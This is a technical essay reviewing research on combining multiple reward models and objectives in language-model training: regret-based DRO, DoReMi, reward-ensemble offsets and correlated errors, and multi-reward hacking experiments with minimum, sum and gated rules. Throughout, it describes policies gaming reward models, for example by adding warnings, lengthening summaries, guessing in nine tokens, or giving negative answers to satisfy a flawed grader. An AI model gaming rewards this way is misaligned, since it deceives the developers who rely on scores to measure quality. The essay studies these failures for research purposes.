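The standard reply is to subtract the part of the loss that training can't remove. A group's regret is its current loss minus its floor, the lowest loss that any available classifier could reach on it. Suppose group A has a loss of 1.05 and a floor of 1.00, while group B has a loss of 0.60 and a floor of 0.10. Training on the worst loss focuses on A, although A's loss can fall by only 0.05. It stays on A even after that improvement, and B's loss could then rise from 0.60 to 1.00 without changing the worst loss. Training on the worst regret focuses on B, which has a regret of 0.50, and moves to A only once B's loss has fallen below 0.15.

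Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example in which the two rules choose different predictors. One data source always produces the value 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The task is to choose a single estimate for both means, and only two are available:

| Estimate | Squared loss, constant source | Squared loss, random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
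|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Any estimate has a loss of at least 0.25 on the random source. Minimizing the worst loss therefore gives 0.6, which is slightly better than 0.3 on that source but far from the constant source's mean. Minimizing the worst regret gives 0.3, which is within 0.2 of both means.

For the squared loss, this correction is exact if the available predictors include the best one for each group. Label noise then cancels out, and the worst regret is the largest average squared distance, across groups, from the group's best predictions. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) notes that the solution stays the same no matter how noisy any group becomes. It also proves that minimizing the worst regret over the training groups minimizes the worst regret over all mixtures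 of those groups. These results assume unlimited data, but with a finite sample a noisy group is still harder to learn from.

Language-model developers have used a version of this idea to choose training data. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, wanted to know how much text to take from each of 22 sources, including web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, however good the model is. The team therefore trained a small reference model in the ordinary way, then trained a second small model with Group DRO on its excess loss:

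$$\text{excess loss} = \ell_{\text{model}} - \ell_{\text{reference}}$$

A source has a high excess loss if the reference model predicts its text well but the new model doesn't yet. Xie and colleagues averaged the source weights over this training run and used the averages to select data for an 8-billion-parameter model. That model predicted text from all 22 sources better than one trained on the original mixture. It was also 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average across five question-answering and word-prediction tests, and it reached the other model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Choosing sources by raw loss alone, or choosing those the reference model predicted best, didn't produce the same gains.

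The reference model's loss is only a rough estimate of the lowest achievable loss. The new model can do better than the reference, in which case DoReMi counts the difference as zero. The estimate also affects the weights. With models of 280 million parameters, 61% of the weight went to one collection of web pages, but with models of 1 billion parameters, a different collection gained the most weight.

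Minimizing regret can also produce a worse compromise, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. Three predictors have these losses on two groups:

| Predictor | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The third predictor seems the sensible choice because it is far better than the second on group 2 and almost as good on group 1. Worst loss selects it, but worst regret selects the second. They differ because the first predictor sets a floor of zero loss on group 1, which no acceptable predictor comes near. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could produce such a floor in practice.

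### What the guarantees cover

Using regret also requires more data, because training has to establish how low each group's loss can go. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study $k$ sources of noisy labels that share a single best classifier. Let $d$ measure how complex the available classifiers are and $\epsilon$ be the excess error that the learner will accept. Without noise, the number of labels needed grows roughly as $(d+k)/\epsilon$, so extra sources are cheap. When the labels are noisy and the learner has to match the unknown floor of every source, it needs at least on the order of

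$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big[\, d \;+\; k \min\big(d,\, 1/\epsilon\big) \;+\; k\sqrt{d} \,\Big]$$

The middle term is the number of labels needed to check whether a classifier is already close to the floor. Distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 10,000 labels per source, unless the classifiers are simple enough to learn each source separately. The last term is the number of extra labels needed because the floors are unknown. It matters mainly when there are many sources. With three sources and $d = 1{,}000$, it is about a tenth of the first term, if the constants omitted from the formula are similar.

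*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows labels to be wrong in any way, but it doesn't remove the noise floor. For a model with a single artificial neuron, the paper proves that the squared distance between the weights its algorithm learns and the best weights is at most a constant times the best achievable worst-group loss, plus a small error. That loss includes the noise, so one badly labeled group weakens the guarantee for the whole model. The best weights are defined as those with the lowest worst-group loss, which was the wrong target in Agarwal and Zhang's first example.

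Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, distinguish corrupted training data from later changes in the data the model encounters. If an adversary has replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples, their method estimates the worst-case loss to within an error proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Cutting the corrupted share from 20% to 5% would therefore halve the error bound. The theorem covers gradual shifts in the data, but not named groups with different noise levels.

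Jo and colleagues start from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and give more weight to training examples that resemble it. They offer no guarantee of accuracy, but in their experiments this kept worst-group accuracy high even when the noise was concentrated in minority groups. For reward models, the equivalent would be a small set of responses that careful judges had scored on every quality.

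### From losses to reward scores

The experiments with noisy groups support the critics only if errors in a reward model behave like errors in labels, and often they don't. Label noise always adds to a group's expected loss, because a variance can't be negative, whereas a reward model may score a response too high or too low. If it scores half the responses 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, the average score is still correct. The same errors in the labels of a squared loss would add 0.04 to the average loss, because squaring makes them all positive.

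Some rewards do resemble the noisy group. If a reward compares final answers with an answer key and 20% of the answers in the key are wrong, a language model that solves every problem will score about 0.80. Once the other rewards have risen above that, a minimum over average scores would select this reward for the rest of training, and the model could then raise it only by reproducing the mistakes in the key. Flipped preference labels can have a similar effect, as in the earlier tone example, but only once the answers are better than the zero point.

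The result would also apply directly if developers used Group DRO to train a reward model on several kinds of comparison. The training would then minimize a loss on human labels and would tend to concentrate on the kind of comparison people disagree about most.

In one respect, the danger is probably greater than the experiment by Piratla and colleagues suggests. Their three groups all followed the same true rule, so training on the noisy group still taught the classifier something useful about the clean ones. But an assistant that trains only on tone may learn nothing about correctness.

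Regret also has clear advantages for rewards. An objective's regret would be the best average score that training could reach on it, minus its present average. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes both averages by the same amount, so the regret stays the same. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related definition that also ignores such constants. The paper contrasts this with methods that must set the zero point by an outside convention, such as giving the answer "I don't know" a reward of zero.

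Using regret would also keep training from prioritizing a reward model that barely responds to improvement. If its score is 0.40 and training on it alone reaches only 0.42, its regret is 0.02 and another objective will take priority. The failed run on mathematics problems shows that regret can also protect a reliable reward. Accuracy had fallen by 0.168, so its regret was at least that large. The format and length rewards were only 0.12 short of their combined maximum, so regret would have prioritized accuracy. But a difficult objective could look like a broken one if training on it alone makes no progress.

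Subtracting the best score doesn't correct the scale. In the earlier example, flipping a third of the tone labels shrank a true gap of 2.2 points to 0.55. If correctness and tone are both 2.2 points short of their best, the measured regrets are 2.2 and 0.55. Training will then directly train only correctness until its regret falls to 0.55. Regret therefore puts too little pressure on the objective with noisy labels, whereas the critics predict that the minimum rule puts too much.

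### The best attainable score may be a hack

A further objection concerns how developers would find the best attainable score. It is an argument, not an experimental finding.

For classifiers, Agarwal and Zhang estimate each group's floor by fitting a model to that group alone. A large network could memorize the group's labels and reach zero loss, which would make the estimated floor too low and regret equal to the loss itself. Developers can detect this by testing the network on labeled examples it wasn't trained on.

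The equivalent for rewards is to train a copy of the assistant on one reward model alone and record the highest score it reaches. New prompts don't provide the same check, because the same reward model scores the answers. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked. The more thoroughly developers search for the best attainable score, the more likely they are to record one that the assistant reached by exploiting the reward model's errors.

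Suppose the assistant scores 0.6 for correctness and could reach 0.9. It scores 0.7 for safety, and the safest possible answers would score 0.8. The true regrets are 0.3 and 0.1, so correctness should come first, and the minimum rule would choose it too. But the safety model's scores have no upper limit, and the separate training run finds a form of warning that scores 1.2. The measured regret for safety is now 0.5, so training will focus on safety until its score passes 0.9, which only the warning can achieve. In this case, using regret shifts training from an accurate reward model to a gameable one.

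Developers could limit the problem by setting a less ambitious target. DoReMi's reference model trains on the whole mixture of text, not on each source separately. Similarly, developers could compare each reward with the score of an assistant trained on the average of all the rewards, with an ordinary KL penalty. This would exclude hacks that appear only under heavy optimization of a single reward, but hacks that also appear in ordinary training would still raise the target. Developers would need evidence from outside the reward model, such as human ratings of its highest-scoring answers, to find out that honest answers can't score above 0.8 for safety.

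## Whether reward models share errors and a common zero

Checking a reward model against other reward models costs less than collecting human ratings. If one safety model overrates answers that open with a warning, a second one may not, and taking the minimum would discard the inflated score. This works only if the two models' scores have a common zero and the models make their mistakes on different responses, and ordinary preference training doesn't ensure either condition.

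### A free constant for every prompt

Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. So if a reward model $r(x, y)$ fits the comparisons, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, then

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)$$

fits them equally well for any function $C$. The five-output example shifted all of one proxy's scores by the same amount. Here the shift can change from prompt to prompt, which makes it harder to find and remove.

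Suppose two safety models, A and B, each score good answers about a point above bad ones. B scores every answer 3 points higher than A does on cooking questions and 3 points lower on medical ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, these offsets average to zero, so subtracting each model's overall average doesn't remove them. The minimum therefore uses only A's scores on cooking questions and only B's on medical ones. If B overrates warnings, A's scores can't correct that error on medical questions.

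Taking the mean avoids this problem because the two constants average to a single constant for the prompt, which shifts the rewards of all its responses equally. Best-of-n therefore picks the same response, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and the median meaningless when reward models have different constants. Their repair adds a term to the loss for each training pair, in which $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

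$$-\log P(y^+ \succ y^-) \;+\; \eta\,\big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$$

The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. Training can therefore bring the sum to zero without fitting the comparisons any worse, so a small weight on the second term is enough, and the team used $\eta = 0.01$. For a prompt with one pair, zero ends up halfway between the two responses' scores, so models trained on the same pairs have the same zero.

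Developers can also set the constant after training. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, but any error in the reference's score then shifts every score for that prompt by the same amount. Subtracting each model's average score over a group of responses, before taking the minimum, reduces the effect of such errors. Reward models that learn from individually labeled examples, such as summaries marked as supported or unsupported by their source, don't need this adjustment because the labels set the zero.

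### Where the repair falls short

The added term sets zero at the average of the responses in the training pairs, so two models with different training pairs can still have different zeros. Suppose the safety model was trained on answers to dangerous requests, with an average true safety of 0.3, and the tone model was trained on polished answers, with an average true tone of 0.7. If both models otherwise have the same scale, a response whose true safety and tone are both 0.6 scores 0.3 for safety and −0.1 for tone. The minimum would then be the tone score, so only an improvement in tone would raise the reward.

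The free constant can even vary within a single prompt. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe data in which labelers compare refusals only with other refusals and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Such data don't determine the reward gap between the two groups, so a reward model can score either group far above the other and still fit every comparison. The same can happen if labelers never compare answers that use web search with answers that don't.

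With the added term, a sufficiently flexible model would center both groups on zero. An average refusal would then score the same as an average helpful answer, even when the assistant should refuse. The members of an ensemble trained on these pairs would have a common zero, but they would also have the same gap between the groups, and so could share an error.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

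Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how much reward models share errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles faithfully.

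The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For TL;DR at the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged under optimization. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score for the pick was 2.21 points above its score for an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 points with models that had different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore revealed 0.25 points of inflation, less than half of the 0.53 points revealed by the others.

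The team built two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a pretrain ensemble had different pretraining, while those of a fine-tune ensemble shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. A larger reward model judged the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it scored the selected response above one from the starting model, with 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for conversation:

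| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Conversation, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Conversation, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
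| Conversation, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Different pretraining helped in every row of the table. The minimum beat the mean only with the smallest models on TL;DR, by 0.6 points, and lost by 0.9 to 2.4 points elsewhere. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem for small models on this task, which would favor a cautious rule like the minimum. In conversation, the minimum of the smallest fine-tune ensemble won 72.5% of the time, no better than a single model.

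These results come from best-of-n. Coste and colleagues found the minimum more useful in reinforcement learning, but Eisenstein and colleagues don't report it there. They report the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, which is the closest of the three to the minimum because it also penalizes disagreement. This rule was not consistently better or worse than the mean. With pretrain ensembles on TL;DR at the weakest KL penalty, it scored 2.40 against the mean's 2.37 at the largest size, and −0.96 against −0.82 at the smallest.

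Pretrain ensembles did not stop overoptimization. With the smallest reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the policy's score from −0.34 to −0.82 when it was trained against the ensemble mean, and from −0.46 to −1.78 when it was trained against a single model. These scores may understate the damage, because the larger reward model that gave them was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on that data showed more reward hacking.

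### Tricks that the whole ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in style that no ensemble had prevented. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean score, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When models were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors.

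The same changes appeared in policies trained on individual members. All five members encouraged the short, vague summaries, so taking the minimum would probably have encouraged them too. The effect on lists is less clear, because lists reached about 50% of answers with only three of the five members. If the other two didn't score lists higher, they might have kept lists from raising the minimum.

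Part of the explanation may be that ensemble members can agree even when they are all wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but were overconfident far from their training data. Optimization moves the language model's outputs into such regions. If every member has learned from ordinary summaries that a little more detail is better, all of them may score a bloated summary highly, and their agreement makes the score look reliable.

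### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a shared error reduces the value of averaging. They treat each judge's score (a judge can be a reward model or a language model asked to grade) as the sum of the true quality, a constant for the prompt and an error that varies between responses. If $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error in their mean has variance

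$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Five judges with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.98, and the equivalent would stay below 2 however many were added.

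The variance matters because best-of-n searches for errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean overrates the best-scoring of $n$ responses by an expected amount of at most

$$\bar{b} + \sqrt{2 v \log n}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the averaged error and $\bar{b}$ is the judges' average constant for the prompt. With $\sigma = 1$ and 32 responses, the second term is 2.6 for a single judge, 2.0 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 for five independent judges.

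Measurements of real panels come close to this example. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven companies to label the relation between two sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

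Kohli's panel also judged 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, where it was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 95.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

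Afrin and Shihab's formulas cover the mean and other fixed weightings, not the minimum. A minimum fails when every judge overrates the same bad response. In the earlier example of five models that each overrate 30% of bad responses, all five overrate the same one 0.24% of the time if their errors are independent. If their errors coincide on half the responses and are independent on the rest, the correlation is 0.5 and the joint failure rate rises to 15%. If the chance of being overrated instead varies smoothly across responses, with the same correlation, the rate is 11%. The effective number of judges is therefore only a rough guide to how well a minimum will work. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Josef Chen that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail together.

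### What disagreement cannot reveal

An ensemble's disagreement measures only the part of the error that its members don't share. If the judges have the same constant for each prompt, the average variance among their scores is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1 - \rho)$$

The expected disagreement among the judges and the variance of their averaged error add up to exactly $\sigma^2$, the error variance of a single judge. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, 40% of the error variance appears as disagreement and 60% remains in the mean. As the correlation rises, disagreement shrinks and the error in the mean grows, so a panel can look more reliable even though its average has become less accurate.

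Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared part. Take any quantity $h$ that varies between responses and averages zero for each prompt. Add it to the true quality of every response and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

Each judge's score is the sum of the score the list deserves and the judge's error, so lowering the first and raising every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if five judges all give a list 0.8, the list may deserve 0.8, or it may deserve 0.5 and all five may overrate it by 0.3. Because the scores are the same in both cases, any rule that uses only the scores, including the minimum and the mean, must treat the two cases alike.

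Separating the judges' shared error from true quality requires an anchor, meaning a measure of quality from outside the panel, or a further assumption about the errors. The anchor could be human ratings or an exact check of the answer. Many studies use a stronger reward model, which has errors of its own. Subtracting its score from every judge's score puts its error into all the differences, where it can't be distinguished from an error the judges share.

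Two anchors can solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Researchers calculate each judge's error relative to each anchor, then take the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the anchors' own noise. Independent anchors may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors, the correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one model tended to rank higher what the other ranked lower.

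This makes their measurements of real reward models hard to interpret. A panel of four reward models from three model families counted as about 1.5 independent judges when a separate reward model served as the anchor. Random errors in the anchor would make this figure too low, while errors it shared with the panel would make it too high.

### More members with the same bias

Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider an ensemble that averages the scores of $n$ reward models drawn independently from one training process, such as repeated runs with new seeds. Let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward model that this process would produce over infinitely many runs. They prove that as $n$ grows, a language model trained optimally on the ensemble's mean score, with a fixed KL penalty, earns a true reward that approaches that of one trained the same way on $\bar{r}$. The expected gap shrinks in proportion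 to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A large enough ensemble removes the damage from reward-model errors if $\bar{r}$ equals the true reward, but if the training process is biased, the ensemble converges to the policy for the biased reward. The paper offers this as an explanation for the shared tricks that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

A weak KL penalty amplifies the effect of the bias. Under optimal training with a penalty of size $\lambda$, overrating a response by $b$ multiplies its probability by $e^{b/\lambda}$ before normalization. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and a typical error is 0.5, this factor is about 150. Averaging 25 models with independent errors reduces the typical error to 0.1 and the factor to 2.7, but if all 25 make the same error, the factor stays at about 150.

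The theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size. The constant in front of $1/\sqrt{n}$ can be as large as $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $B$ is the largest possible score. With $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is nearly 5 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing for an ensemble of practical size.

The theorem also applies only to the mean. As an ensemble grows, its minimum score for a response approaches the lowest score that the training process could produce. That limit may be far below the true reward, even when the models are right on average. If every possible training run would overrate the response, the limit is still too high.

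### When the choice of rule matters

The same split into shared and separate errors shows how the minimum compares with the mean. Take five judges whose errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and let a part with variance $\rho$ be common to all five. The lowest of five independent normal errors has about 45% of the variance of one, while their mean has 20%. The error variance is therefore $\rho + 0.45(1-\rho)$ for the minimum and $\rho + 0.2(1-\rho)$ for the mean:

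| Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Error variance, mean | Error variance, minimum | Average gap between mean and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

When the reward models' errors are independent, the minimum has more than twice as much error variance as the mean, which may partly explain why it usually did worse in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Its advantage is that it penalizes responses on which the reward models disagree, since the gap in the last column widens with disagreement. The gap and the difference in variance both shrink as the errors become more correlated, and at a correlation of 0.9 the two rules are almost the same.

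Afrin and Shihab's comparison fits this. Five judges each scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by minimum score gave a correct answer on 13 problems, compared with 12 for the mean and 9 for the best single judge, but the test was too small to show whether the minimum was better than the mean. More elaborate rules also helped Kohli's panel little. The best stable method closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges.

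Different constants have a much larger effect. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and one of the five judges scores every response to a prompt 3 points too low. That judge then gives the lowest score more than 99% of the time, so taking the minimum is nearly the same as using that judge alone. The mean still uses all five judges and ranks the responses as before. In the TL;DR experiment with the largest reward models, constants much larger than the differences between members would have cut the minimum's win rate from 88.3% to about 85.3%, the average for a single model, and left the mean's win rate at 90.0%.

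In an ensemble of equally good models, the loss stops there, because any member is a reasonable substitute for the rest. The loss can be far greater when one model is much less reliable than the others, or when each measures a different quality. If the assistant's safety model has a very low constant on medical questions and its tone model has one on cooking questions, the minimum will train only safety on the first and only tone on the second, however good the answers are. The average would weight correctness, tone and safety equally on both. But if all three models give longer answers an extra half point, the average and the minimum both rise by half a point, and the assistant learns to write longer answers under either rule.

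## What the minimum rule does when one reward is easy to game

When rewards are summed, a response can collect points from an easy reward while failing a hard one. Taking the minimum seems to rule this out, because success on the easy reward earns nothing until the response also succeeds on the hard one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on language models that were rewarded for correct answers and for something much easier. Training on the minimum often ended as badly as training on the sum, though apparently for a different reason.

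### One hard reward and one easy one

The paper begins with a simplified case. There is a primary reward $R_P$, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, such as brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions. One never earns anything, and the other two have these chances of each outcome:

| Outcome | Auxiliary-favoring action | Primary-favoring action |
|---|---|---|
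| Both rewards | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Auxiliary reward only | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Primary reward only | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
| Neither | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt at the hard task succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards. The action that favors the auxiliary reward always earns something, while the one that favors the primary reward sometimes earns nothing.

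The theorem covers symmetric aggregation rules, which give the same result when the two scores trade places. Suppose such a rule $f$ never falls when a score rises, and pays more for one success than for none. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO then converges to the auxiliary-favoring action from any starting policy. (The proof replaces each random update with its average.) The auxiliary-favoring action wins because its average reward is higher by

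$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and a plain sum, the auxiliary-favoring action earns 1.10 on average and the primary-favoring one 1.01. If the designers value correctness nine times as much as brevity, the true rewards are 0.19 for the auxiliary-favoring action and 0.83 for the primary-favoring one. Li and colleagues calculate that if the policy starts out choosing the primary-favoring action 45% of the time and the auxiliary-favoring one 5%, it first moves towards the primary-favoring action and later abandons it.

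The theorem also applies to a soft minimum. At $\tau = 0.1$, a soft minimum gives a reward of about 0.07 for one success out of two, which is more than the 0 it gives for none. GRPO magnifies this small difference. If a group contains no correct answers, each reward is 0 or 0.07, and dividing by their standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The log-sigmoid rule of Wang and colleagues is no better here. When each reward has only two values, that rule is a linear function of the number of successes, so under GRPO it gives the same advantages as the sum.

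The strict minimum avoids this problem because it gives no reward for a single success. The formula then gives a difference of zero, and both actions earn the reward with probability $\eta$. This removes the incentive to choose the auxiliary-favoring action without creating one to choose the other. The paper's analysis of a boundary case with the same reward probabilities implies that GRPO would settle on whichever action was more common at the start. If the rewards are incompatible ($\eta = 0$), every response scores zero and the policy learns nothing.

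### What happened in training

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, without a KL penalty in the main comparison. The primary reward was 1 if the final answer was correct. The auxiliary reward was 1 for a response of fewer than 200 tokens in one setting, and 1 for a negative final answer in the other. The second auxiliary reward was deliberately wrong, to imitate a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer.

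The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
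| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gated | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The Lagrangian rule adds a multiple of the auxiliary reward to the primary one. It raises the multiple when fewer than half of the responses earn the auxiliary reward and lowers it when more than half do. In these runs, the gated rule, which is the paper's own proposal, gave a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one, and 1 for a correct one that also earned the auxiliary reward.

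With the brevity reward, training on the minimum reduced the average response from nearly 500 tokens to nine, which is enough for an answer but no working. The sum and the Lagrangian rule produced the same nine-token guesses, as did the weighted sum on the larger model.

Under the minimum, the two models responded differently to the negative-answer reward. The smaller one improved on its starting point without learning to game the reward, and only 3.9% of its answers were negative. But it ended well below the model trained on correctness alone, probably because the minimum could reward answers on only 5% of the problems. The larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time and solved almost no problems. The paper reports one figure per setting, so the difference between the two sizes could be partly due to chance.

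The weighted sum had the opposite pattern: the larger model avoided the trick and the smaller one adopted it. Nearly all of the smaller model's answers ended up negative whether the auxiliary reward had 10% of the weight or 50%, and a smaller weight only delayed this. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also found weights hard to use when one reward is much easier than the other. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit.

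These results are bad for the minimum, but they don't show that it is worse than the sum. Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the brevity setting, the smaller model trained on the minimum learned to reason within a 128-token limit and got 55 to 62% of problems right on a single attempt, while the one trained on the sum collapsed to guessing and got 26 to 29% right. With the negative-answer reward, pass@4 fell to about 0.08 under both rules on the smaller model, and on the larger model it was 0.235 with the minimum and 0.075 with the sum. Across the four models and two auxiliary rewards, the minimum did clearly better than the sum in three of eight comparisons and about as well or as badly in the other five.

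### A bad optimum or a failure to reach the optimum

Training on a reward can go wrong because the behavior that scores highest is bad, in which case better training would make things worse. It can also go wrong because training gets stuck at behavior that scores poorly even by that reward, in which case better training could help without any change to the rule.

In the brevity setting, the average minimum equals the share of responses that are both correct and short, so we can score every trained model by the minimum rule's own standard. The sum can be averaged in the same way:

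| Model trained on | Average sum, 1.7B | Average minimum, 1.7B | Average sum, 4B | Average minimum, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.119 | 0.119 | 1.207 | 0.207 |
| Minimum | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.205 | 0.205 |
| Gated reward | 0.832 | 0.164 | 1.143 | 0.332 |

The models trained on the gated reward scored higher on the minimum than the models trained on the minimum itself. Relative to the noise of about 0.02 in each figure, the gap is modest for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. The nine-token guesses therefore did not maximize the minimum, and training failed to find better behavior that the model was capable of. The guesses scored higher on the sum than the gated models did, so training on the sum would not favor switching from guessing to the gated models' behavior.

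Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's responses were both correct and short. A correct answer of 400 tokens received no reward, while about a quarter of the few short answers were correct. Writing shorter answers was therefore a quick way to raise the reward, and it raised the average minimum about twentyfold. To raise it further, the model would have had to start reasoning again, in under 200 tokens.

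By then the smaller model had almost nothing to learn from. It solved 12.5% of the held-out problems on a single attempt and 14.2% within four attempts. Because these figures are so close, at most about 7% of the problems can have had both right and wrong answers among the four attempts. If the training problems were similar, most GRPO groups had identical rewards and provided no learning signal. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar explanation for the failed run that led to AMRP.

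The Lagrangian run is further evidence that the model was stuck once it had stopped reasoning, even with the easy reward removed. After more than half of the responses were short, the multiplier on the brevity reward fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the model trained on correctness alone for the rest of the 500 steps. Training on correctness alone from the original starting point had produced a pass@4 of 0.481, but this run finished at 0.140.

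The gated rule's general form helps to isolate what the minimum lacks:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R_P \, \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

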